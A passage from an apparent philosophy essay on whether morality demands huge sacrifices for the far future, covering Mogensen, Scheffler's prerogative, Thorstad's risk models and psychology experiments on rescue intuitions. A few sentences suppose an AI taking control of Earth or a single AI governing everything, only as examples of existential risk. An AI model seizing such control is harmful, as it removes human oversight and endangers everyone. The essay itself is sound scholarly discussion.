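Mogensen is right that Murphy's principle gives little protection here. The principle limits how much each person must sacrifice, and imagining that our descendants will act virtuously raises that limit until it no longer protects anyone. But raising the limit does not increase what we must actually do, because the principle never demands more than a requirement to do as much good as possible would. If our descendants will in fact squander what we leave them, saving for them does little good, and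 nobody has to do it.

The effect extends to aid because Murphy's limit depends on how well off a person would be under full compliance, whatever good they then do. If full compliance would leave us to live on 3 per cent of our output, a donor who gives $30,000 a year for malaria nets is still far above the limit and cannot use it to refuse to give more. To keep the $292 share, we would have to treat poverty relief as a separate task with its own limit. People would then also owe a share of every other worthy task, although ten shares of that size would total less than $3,000 a year.

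The argument from saving also carries over only partly to AI, because there is always more to save, whereas a particular danger can be nearly eliminated. If $20 billion a year would deal with the danger from AI, a more valuable future does not raise that to $200 billion, but it does make smaller precautions worth buying. Suppose another $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction this century by only one in a million. With 100 billion future lives at stake, it would save 100,000 lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, which is more than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. With ten trillion at stake, it would save each life for $100. People who expected perfect descendants and counted future lives in full would therefore keep paying for safety long after the main danger had passed.

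The saving model has limits too, because it may overstate what most later generations owe. A reader of the *Summary*, objecting to another of Mogensen's arguments, pointed out that exponential growth will probably stop within a few thousand years, and that later generations will have much less influence on the future than we do. This would not reduce what people alive now owe, since they would be among those with the most influence.

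Murphy could revise his principle to assume full compliance only by people alive today, and to rely on what we expect later generations to do. This would fit the original complaint, which was about contemporaries who could do the work but won't. It would also prevent our limit from rising merely because we assumed that our descendants would comply. But if we do expect them to look after the world, the limit stays just as high.

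## Whether personal prerogatives survive astronomical stakes

Even people who think they must make up for others' failures usually think they may put themselves first to some extent. They think they need not lose both legs to save a stranger, and that they may buy a piano even if the money would do more good in Togo. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler turned this permission into a formula, which sensibly limits what people owe to the distant poor. But the limit seems to vanish once the far future counts, because so many people could live then.

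### Counting oneself more than others

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is always the one with the best results, judged impartially. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams objected that it requires people to treat the projects that define their lives as no more important than anyone else's. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler proposed that people may multiply their own gains and losses by some number M, greater than one, before comparing them with other people's. A person may decline a sacrifice unless it benefits others more than M times as much as it harms that person. If M is 50, someone may refuse to die to save 49 people, but not to save 51.

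This limits aid in the case of the person with the piano, who has $80,000 a year. If we again assume that a 10 per cent rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, a dollar does 80 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year, close to the line for extreme poverty, as it does for the donor. The ratio falls as the donor gives money away and has less left. When it reaches M, the donor may stop giving.

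| M | What the donor may keep | What the donor must give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $79,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 80 | $80,000 | Nothing |

With an M of 50, the donor gives up the $30,000 they spend on luxuries, just as Singer's weak principle would require.

Donations that save lives are harder to refuse than donations that give people cash. Suppose losing $4,100 is as bad for the donor as losing three weeks of life, and the gift saves a child who will live another sixty years. The child gains about 1,000 times as much as the donor loses, so the donor may refuse only if M is at least about 1,000. Even with an M of 1,000, which is high, they must save a child from a pond unless the rescue would be worse for them than losing about three weeks of life. So far, some values of M limit the duty to give aid without excusing anyone who walks past the pond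 to keep their trousers clean.

### A hundred million strangers

Mogensen (2021) argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that philosophers have misunderstood how much morality could demand because they have thought mainly about what the rich owe to the poor. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future. Someone who wanted to do as much good as possible would mostly be concerned with them.

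In his talk on the subject, Mogensen applies a calculation of Bostrom's to Scheffler's proposal. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, saves 100 million of those 10<sup>16</sup> lives in expectation. If you could lower the risk by slightly more than that, but only by dying, you may refuse only if M is at least about 100 million. Larger estimates of the number of future lives allow for space settlement and digital minds. If we give these even a 1 per cent chance of being right, Bostrom's figures imply that M must be about 10<sup>20</sup> for you to be allowed to refuse to die for a far smaller reduction in risk. Mogensen calls multipliers like these "beyond obscene".

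Very large values of M give the wrong result in the pond case. If M is 100 million, a passer-by may give their own losses 100 million times the weight of a stranger's. A child who drowns might lose sixty years of life, and sixty years divided by 100 million is about 19 seconds. The passer-by could then let the child drown rather than lose 20 seconds of their own life, and could let 760 children drown rather than lose a four-hour afternoon.

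Using a moderate M for living people and an enormous one for future people would give future people far less weight. The *Summary* of Mogensen's paper points out that this is very hard to justify if future people are much like us, with different cultures and better technology. A better response is to deny that we must ever create happy lives, as Mogensen suggested elsewhere with his Non-Requiring View.

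But Mogensen thinks the stakes would remain astronomical because the far future will also contain lives of terrible suffering. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after a short and painful life, affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, it would affect about 31 billion children among 10<sup>16</sup> people. Preventing a third of these cases would spare more children than there are people alive today. This argument assumes that each additional life of suffering is as bad as the last. It also changes what morality demands of us, because people who count only bad future lives have a strong reason to make the future less painful, but for them extinction would have the advantage of preventing those lives.

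How large M must be depends on whether future people count. To excuse you from dying to lower the risk by one in 100 million, M would have to be a million if we count the 100 trillion future people that Greaves and colleagues expect, but only 80, which is not obscene, if we count just the eight billion people now alive.

### A ceiling on sacrifice

An alternative is to set an absolute ceiling on how much anyone must sacrifice, however much good the sacrifice would do. In Pummer's example, a person must endure 360 days of pain to save 1,000 lives, but need not endure 370 days to save billions. Such a ceiling doesn't rise with the number of future people at stake, and it doesn't excuse anyone from saving the child in the pond.

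The table compares the two views on three sacrifices, with invented losses. A donor who makes the gift loses a five-hundredth of their remaining life, or about a month, and lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. A person who takes a less satisfying career than they would have chosen loses a fifth of the value of their remaining life and lowers the risk by one in a billion. Dying lowers it by one in 100 million. The middle columns show how large M must be for the person to refuse, and the last column assumes a ceiling about as bad as a year of pain.

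| Sacrifice | M needed if only the living count | M needed with 100 trillion future people | M needed with 10<sup>16</sup> future people | Under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gift | 400 | 5 million | 500 million | Required, if the chance of success is worth that much |
| A career | 40 | 500,000 | 50 million | Optional |
| A life | 80 | 1 million | 100 million | Optional |

Justifying a refusal to make the gift takes the largest M, because the gift costs so little for what it achieves. Someone who counts 10<sup>16</sup> future people would have to make it even if they weighted their own interests 100 million times as heavily as a stranger's (an M of 100 million). If only living people count, an M of 50 oddly allows the person to keep their career but requires them to give up their life.

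The ceiling gives the answers most people would expect in all three cases, but it goes wrong when success is certain. Suppose a dying person could prevent human extinction, but only by enduring 370 days of pain to stay alive long enough to do it. Because they are already dying, the threat of extinction gives them no selfish reason to accept. Pummer's ceiling would permit them to refuse and let everyone die, which is very hard to believe. An M of 50 would require them to endure the pain.

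The ceiling on required sacrifice could rise gradually with the number of lives at stake, to 370 days for a million lives and 390 for a billion. But if the ceiling levels out, then past some point a person may refuse a tiny extra sacrifice that would save vastly more people. If it never levels out, they will again have to give up everything if enough future lives are at stake.

A ceiling also doesn't determine how much people must sacrifice below it. When the stakes are astronomical, almost any useful sacrifice is worth making, so everyone would have to give until they reached the ceiling. If the ceiling applied to each act separately, people would face the endless series of rescues that ruined Lisa, so it would have to apply to the total they sacrifice over a lifetime. How much it protected them would then depend on its level. A ceiling of a year's pain, or something equally bad, would protect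 people's lives and careers but could still leave them required to give up most of their savings.

Without a prerogative of either kind, people would be allowed to rest only in order to work better afterwards. *The tyranny of existential risk* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the defence that friendship and love keep people productive and motivated, but objects that this defence weakens as the time left to prevent a catastrophe gets shorter. A holiday may make up for the lost work over a thirty-year career, but it will make up for much less of it if the danger from AI is settled within three years. Friendship also requires valuing friends as more than a way to recover from work.

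### Demands in a just world

Consequentialists often reply that their view demands so much because of the state of the world. Elizabeth Ashford argues that comfortably off people face a "constant emergency situation", because others are always in severe need and modern communications make it possible to help them. Peter Railton says that consequentialism would disrupt our lives much less if wealth were more equally distributed and governments responded better to people's needs. On this view, we should judge a moral theory by what it requires in a decent world rather than in ours.

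Mogensen agrees that a basic moral theory, if true, should be true in every possible world, however bad that world is. But he thinks morality could be equally demanding in a just world. In the economic model that implied each generation should save about 97 per cent of its output, everyone within a generation was equally rich, and the economy grew steadily without any emergency.

Economists can lower that saving rate by giving more weight to equality. Later generations will probably be richer than we are, so a stronger preference for helping the worse off favours us. Mogensen says that this only replaces one heavy demand with another, because it also increases what rich people owe to poor people now. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of a person's income instead of in proportion to it, the best saving rate falls from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent. But an extra dollar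 is then worth 6,400 times as much to someone on $1,000 a year as to someone on $80,000, instead of 80 times. With an M of 50, the donor could keep only about $7,000 a year instead of $50,000.

A reader of the *Summary* objected to this claim about just worlds, expecting that growth would slow and later generations would have less influence than we do, so that a normal world would be less demanding than ours. This is a good objection to using the saving model to describe most of history. But a just and equal society could still go through a century of rapid growth, and its members would then have to live on very little for the sake of people richer than themselves.

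Mogensen's argument applies less well to the danger from AI than to saving, because companies and governments in a just world would remove most of that danger themselves. An asteroid would threaten a just world as much as ours, although people there would presumably have paid taxes for a defence against it.

### The burdens of people left unhelped

The philosopher David Sobel offers another defense of utilitarianism. People who call it too demanding usually consider only the sacrifices it requires of donors. But a morality that lets donors keep their money requires the poor to bear hunger and disease, which are much heavier burdens. Sobel argues that people who make the objection therefore assume that a burden someone must take on is worse than one that others allow them to suffer, and utilitarians reject that distinction.

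The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty is demanding because of what a person loses by fulfilling it, whether they cause the loss or allow it. If you can save your life only by killing an innocent person, the duty not to kill is very demanding, although it requires you only to let yourself die. This answers Sobel's charge that the objection depends on a distinction between causing and allowing. It does not answer the more troubling part of the complaint, which is why we should ignore the poor person's losses when we ask whether a moral view is reasonable.

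Mogensen argues that Sobel's defence fails for a different reason once utilitarians turn to the far future. Because of the non-identity problem, the people who will live in a worse future bear no burden when we do nothing for them, unless their lives are not worth living. Children at risk of malaria do bear a burden, and utilitarianism adds to it by requiring donors to spend their money on the distant future instead of on bed nets. So the theory places heavy demands on the rich and also requires the poor to go without help.

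This turns Sobel's argument against the view it was meant to defend. But the point has much less force against work to prevent an AI catastrophe that could come soon. The eight billion people it might kill are already alive, and a morality that lets others ignore the danger leaves them to bear a risk of death. Many of the children who need nets are among them. If a gift to AI safety saves more living people than a gift to aid, Sobel's defence still works, because buying nets then leaves the unhelped with greater burdens than funding AI safety would.

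### If the danger never ends

Mogensen's multipliers are enormous only if humanity's future is too. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should expect that future to be much shorter. He accepts expected value and gives future people full moral weight, so that longtermists cannot dismiss his argument by rejecting his ethics.

His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. We have a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> of surviving this one and the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

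*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

That comes to only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose we can remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk but can't change the risk in any later century:

1. The risk this century falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so our chance of surviving it rises by *fr*.
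2. If we survive, we gain this century and a chance of each later one. Together these are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*/*r*.
3. Multiplying the extra chance by what we gain gives *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. If *v* is the value of one century, halving a 20 per cent risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, and halving a 2 per cent risk raises it from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. The gain is the same because a greater risk gives us more to remove but also leaves a shorter future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain us no more than *v*.

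If we instead hold fixed the number of percentage points we remove, prevention is less valuable when the lasting risk is higher. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and the risk is 20 per cent in every century. Surviving this century then gives humanity an expected five more centuries, or 50 billion lives, so lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million saves 500 lives in expectation. M would need to be only 500, rather than Mogensen's 100 million, for you to be excused from dying to achieve that. With an M of 500, you would still have to save the child in the pond unless doing so shortened your life by more than about six weeks.

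Thorstad concludes that pessimists should worry more about the original demandingness objection, which concerns the poor, than about the version that concerns the far future. He calls this welcome news for consequentialists, though they may still have to give a great deal to aid.

But the smaller stakes in Thorstad's model can still be large enough to matter. If $1 billion removes 1 per cent of this century's risk, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed, it saves 100 million lives in expectation in that model, at $10 each. Saving a life through aid costs 410 times as much. The model is therefore a much stronger defence against having to die for a tiny reduction in risk than against having to give money. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be worth doing just for its benefits to people now alive.

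He also tests the result against more hopeful assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth half as much as the present century, while removing a tenth of a 0.2 per cent risk is worth fifty times as much. Faster growth in value widens this gap. Removing 90 per cent of the risk from every century for ever would be worth only 45 centuries if the risk started at 20 per cent.

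### A short danger followed by safety

The result changes if the danger is high now but soon falls to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, a phrase taken from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He compares it to the situation of a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long and happy life after that. It makes sense for that person to do almost anything to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the days they had.

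If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, a cut in this century's risk is worth most of its value through the chance of reaching safety. Thorstad's formula is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*S*,

where *S* is the value of a future that has become safe. The first part can never exceed one century's worth of value. The second can be huge, but it shrinks quickly as *N* grows. The table shows how many centuries of human life we gain by removing a tenth of this century's risk, if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the danger ends.

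| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger ends with this century and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries, or 100 trillion lives. Lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million then saves a million lives in expectation. M would again have to be a million to excuse you from dying to achieve that, and an M that large would also let you leave a child to drown in the pond to save yourself about half an hour.

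Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such safety. People who hope humanity will grow wiser say little about how this would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Settling space would help protect us from asteroids, but a colony on Mars would offer little protection against an AI that had already taken control of Earth. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, just as they eventually spend more on clean air. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists think it comes from technology. He adds that new technology meant to make us safer can itself be dangerous.

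He leaves out the argument that matters most for AI. Bostrom suggested that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting one decision-maker in charge of managing every other risk. Someone could also think that the danger lies mainly in the transition to AI more capable than people, and that humanity would be much safer afterward. Neither claim is well established, and many people would regard a single AI in charge of everything as itself a catastrophe. But both claims make a short period of danger more plausible for AI than for engineered diseases, which people may keep inventing as long as there are laboratories.

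People who are unsure how long the danger will last can weigh different models by their probability instead of choosing one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk will stay at 20 per cent in every century, and a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.01 per cent after this one. Lowering the risk by one in 100 million then saves about 10,500 people in expectation, and the 1 per cent chance accounts for nearly all of them. An M large enough to excuse this person from dying to do so would also let them leave a child in the pond rather than lose a little over two days of life.

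## What psychology shows about intuitions of rescue

Philosophers on every side of this debate rely on judgments about imagined cases, for example that a passer-by must save the child in the pond, or that Lisa may stop saving children and go to the theatre. If these judgments depend on something morally irrelevant, such as how easily people can picture the victim, they are poor evidence of what anyone owes. Psychologists have tested several such influences, mostly by asking people to give away small sums of money.

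### A girl called Rokia

The best-known experiments are in Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). In the first, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then read a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 among those who read the statistics.

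Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to particular victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl.

The same thing happened in two later experiments. In one, with 159 people, those who saw only Rokia's story gave $2.38, those who saw only the statistics gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. In the other, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Those who did arithmetic gave Rokia much less, but neither set of questions changed what people gave in response to the statistics.

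Small and colleagues call this pattern of giving a bias only because people treat similar needs differently. They do not claim that people give too much to Rokia or too little to the others, since no experiment can show how much a person ought to give.

Participants in the first experiment also rated how much moral responsibility they felt to help. Those who read about Rokia did not rate their responsibility significantly higher than those who read the statistics, although among participants who had not read the lesson, they donated more than twice as much. The experiment therefore doesn't show what makes people think they have a duty to give, only what makes them give.

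Rokia's letter also differed from the other one in several ways. It described one child instead of millions, showed her face and promised that the money would go to her. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed nearly all of these differences. They asked for donations to build a house for a needy family, and told some people that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would do so later. Nobody learned anything else about the family, yet people gave more when the charity had already chosen. Vividness can't explain this, because neither group could picture the family better than the other.

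### Later attempts to find the effect

The tendency to give more to a particular person, called the "identifiable victim effect", now looks much smaller than the first experiments suggested. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that whether the victim was identifiable accounts for a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in people's responses. The effect was reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need.

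Even that average may be too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies to allow for this, the average fell to 0.002. They also tried to reproduce the Rokia result. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists their attempt as a failure. In the original experiment, the type of victim accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in gifts, after allowing for the lesson, but Maier and colleagues' estimate was zero, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent.

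Other researchers have had similar trouble. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which a picture or description of a particular child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In two experiments from *The elusive power of the individual victim*, an appeal about one victim did no better than an appeal about many.

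These results make it harder to claim that people ignore malaria only because they cannot see its victims. Nearly everyone thinks they must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, whereas most people think giving to charity is optional. If a face and a name barely change what people give, their absence is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Meeting a drowning child could still move people more than reading about one, since they can put down an appeal even if it includes a photograph.

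### Distance and numbers

Distance may matter even less than vividness. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments that separated distance from the factors that usually accompany it, such as belonging to the same group, and found that distance by itself made no difference to judgments of obligation. Because they asked about obligation rather than donations, their results are more relevant to the philosophical question.

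This supports Unger's report of how people react to his cases, and suggests that few people share Kamm's view that the duty to rescue is stronger when the pond is nearer. Kamm could still be right, since a survey can't settle what we owe. But the result weakens arguments that rely on ordinary intuitions to show that distance matters morally.

*Helping one or helping many?*, which combines 41 studies of 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tended to attract less help. This pattern is harder to defend, because if each victim's need counts, a larger group should attract at least as much help as a smaller one.

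People respond more to numbers when they are asked how much they would give to help one child before they are asked how much they would give to help the whole group. Asking in this order increased the amount people were willing to donate in several of the experiments that found no effect from a child's picture. The first question gives no new information about the children, so people who give more after answering it had probably not thought about how many there were.

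People may also care what proportion of a group they can save. A 1997 study found that participants preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Those 4,500 lives are 41 per cent of the first group and under 2 per cent of the second. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues set out to repeat the finding with 4,799 people in *Numbing or sensitization?*. As their title suggests, it is disputed whether large totals numb people or make them more responsive.

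If people do prefer to save a high proportion of those at risk, that would help explain why the pond seems so different from malaria. The rescuer at the pond saves the only child in danger, while a donor who saves a child from malaria prevents one of about 600,000 deaths that year. The child's life is worth as much in either case. In practice, the preference probably doesn't favour AI safety over aid, even though preventing human extinction would save everybody, because a donor to AI safety sees a tiny contribution to a vast effort rather than a complete rescue.

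### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people see extinction as uniquely bad, using a catastrophe that kills either 80 or 100 per cent of the world's population. They counted a participant as holding this view if the participant thought the last 20 per cent of deaths made a greater difference than the first 80 per cent. They put the question to 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk. In other versions,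 the catastrophe struck zebras or left people unable to have children. In another, they reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, and in a final one they told participants that survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future.

The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

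| Version | British adults | Americans | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Kills people, with a wonderful future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

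Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would come later. The reminder supports this, since it more than doubled the British figure even though participants could have worked out its content themselves. Participants' first answers are therefore weak evidence against the view that losing the future is the worst part of extinction.

But the reminder left the British participants evenly split and most of the Americans unpersuaded. Evidently, many people can think about the long future and still care more about the deaths. The 77 per cent figure doesn't show otherwise, because participants in that version were told that the future would be free of war, crime and depression, which nobody knows. The sterility version is closest to Mogensen's problem of a virus that makes everyone infertile. Even with no deaths to distract them, fewer than half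 of participants thought that losing the last 20 per cent of humanity's fertility was worse than losing the first 80 per cent.

In a separate survey, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether people have a moral obligation to prevent human extinction. The average answer was 5.7 on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). The question did not mention how much sacrifice prevention would require or how likely it was to work, the conditions on which philosophers disagree, so the result supports extending the duty of rescue to catastrophes less strongly than it seems to.

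### How likely extinction would have to be

People give extinction a lower priority when they have to compare it with other problems. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of human extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63 per cent agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

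This was not because people thought extinction was far-fetched. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, but thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction became the top priority. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

A 5 per cent chance that eight billion people will die means 400 million expected deaths. Malaria, at its present rate, would kill about 60 million people in a century. Someone who went by expected deaths alone would therefore consider extinction a much bigger problem than malaria, even without counting future generations.

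Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered at what probability preventing the death of everyone in a city of a million people would become the top priority. Thinking about the city lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not significantly change how they divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care.

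In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, and most learned to do it correctly. The trained group gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group did, and their median estimate of its likelihood was lower, at 5 per cent compared with 12.

These results suggest that people don't set their priorities by multiplying probabilities by deaths, and that teaching them to do so changes little. Their priorities may still be reasonable, because how much money a problem deserves depends on what the money can achieve as well as on the size of the problem. Participants thought governments could do a lot to reduce the risk of extinction (5.8 on a seven-point scale) but that a typical citizen could do much less (3.0). They may also hold the moral view that people who are suffering now should come first.

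These surveys don't measure concern about AI in particular, which appeared only as one possible cause of extinction alongside others like nuclear war and asteroids. They also date from 2022 to 2024, and people who have watched AI advance since then might answer differently.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by showing that it comes from an unreliable source. Applied to rescue, it runs as follows:

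1. People judge that it is wrong to leave the child in the pond but not wrong to ignore an appeal for malaria nets.
2. They judge the cases differently because the child is vivid and the victims of malaria are not.
3. Vividness makes no difference to what we owe.
4. So the fact that people judge the cases differently is no evidence that we owe more to the child in the pond.

Unger argued similarly, attributing the contrast between his cases to how conspicuous each need was. Step 3 is hard to deny, because a child loses no more by drowning in daylight than in the dark. Seeing a child struggle may be better evidence of danger than reading a letter, since letters can exaggerate, but not once we know the letter is true.

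Step 2 is much weaker. The pond differs from a malaria appeal in many ways besides vividness, and the experiments with photographs give little reason to think that vividness is the difference that matters.

Even if every step were true, the argument would not establish which verdict we should change. We could decide that we owe distant children as much as we thought we owed the child in the pond, or that we owe the child in the pond as little as we thought we owed the distant ones. Singer needs us to do the first, but participants who learned about the bias in the Rokia experiment did the second when they donated.

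To choose between them, we can remove the vividness from the pond case and see whether our judgment changes. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer isolates vividness with paired cases in which a bystander gets either a vivid or a dull report of a stranger's danger. For example, a phone might show live video of a stranger struggling in the water, or a line of text with the stranger's position and the minutes left. In both cases, one tap sends help. Ignoring the text seems about as wrong as ignoring the video, and nobody would accept the message's dullness as an excuse. So the duty to save the child in the pond doesn't seem to depend on vividness.

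Suppose the appeal also comes with a vivid video of a named child ill with malaria. Most people would feel worse about deleting it, but many would probably still think donating was optional, especially if they expected another video tomorrow. Unger's case of the holidaymaker who ignores an appeal for children dying nearby suggests the same.

If both verdicts remain when vividness is held constant, vividness explains neither of them, and the difference must come from something else, such as the endless supply of appeals or the many other people who could give. Philosophers disagree about whether these factors matter morally, and psychologists cannot settle the question by calling sensitivity to them a bias.

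A reader who sees both versions of a paired case at once knows exactly what has changed, and may give the same verdict on each only because it would be embarrassing not to. Most experiments avoid this by showing each person one version. The choice of method can reverse the result. *Compassion for all* describes a 2021 study by Erlandsson in which people who compared projects side by side preferred helping many unidentified victims to helping one identified victim. Such comparisons are probably a better guide to what people believe on reflection, while separate judgments are a better guide to how they will behave.

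### Lisa and AI

The donation experiments do little to test Timmerman's claim about repeated rescues. Participants in the Rokia studies received only one request, to donate at most $5. A direct test would describe one, ten or a hundred drowning children to different groups of people, keep the sacrifice required for each rescue the same, and ask when the rescuer may stop.

The findings about numbers probably don't discredit the verdict that Lisa may stop and go to the theatre. People may feel less as the victims multiply, but Lisa meets the children one at a time and in plain view, which should make sympathy for even the hundredth child as strong as it can be. If people still think she may leave, the likelier reason is how much she has already sacrificed, rather than fading sympathy. A better debunking explanation is that people accept the verdict because it suits them.

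An AI catastrophe has no photograph, no precedent and no victim whom anyone can name in advance, so it lacks almost everything that is supposed to move donors. If people refused to treat AI safety as a rescue only for those reasons, that would not be evidence that they owe it nothing. But a gift to AI safety also has a minute chance of success, and describing the gift differently would not change that. In the phone case, a tap that cost £10,000 and had a one in ten billion chance of saving the stranger would seem optional, with or without the video.

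Our intuitions about rescue are less reliable when there is a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Most people can tell that one in ten billion is a very small chance, but they have no sense of how much larger 100 trillion people is than eight billion. Someone who finds it obvious that a gift with such a small chance of saving so many people is not a rescue may be responding to the odds and ignoring the number of lives at stake. This weakens the intuitive case against risky diffusion more than it weakens the case against Singer.

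Vividness can also make people take AI *more* seriously than the evidence warrants. A detailed story of how machines seize power may seem likelier than a bare forecast, although each added detail makes the story less probable. When Gowers asked himself whether he could look his grandson in the face, he was picturing one child among eight billion people. The thought may have helped him take the danger seriously, but he could not learn from it how large the danger was or whether his own efforts would reduce it.
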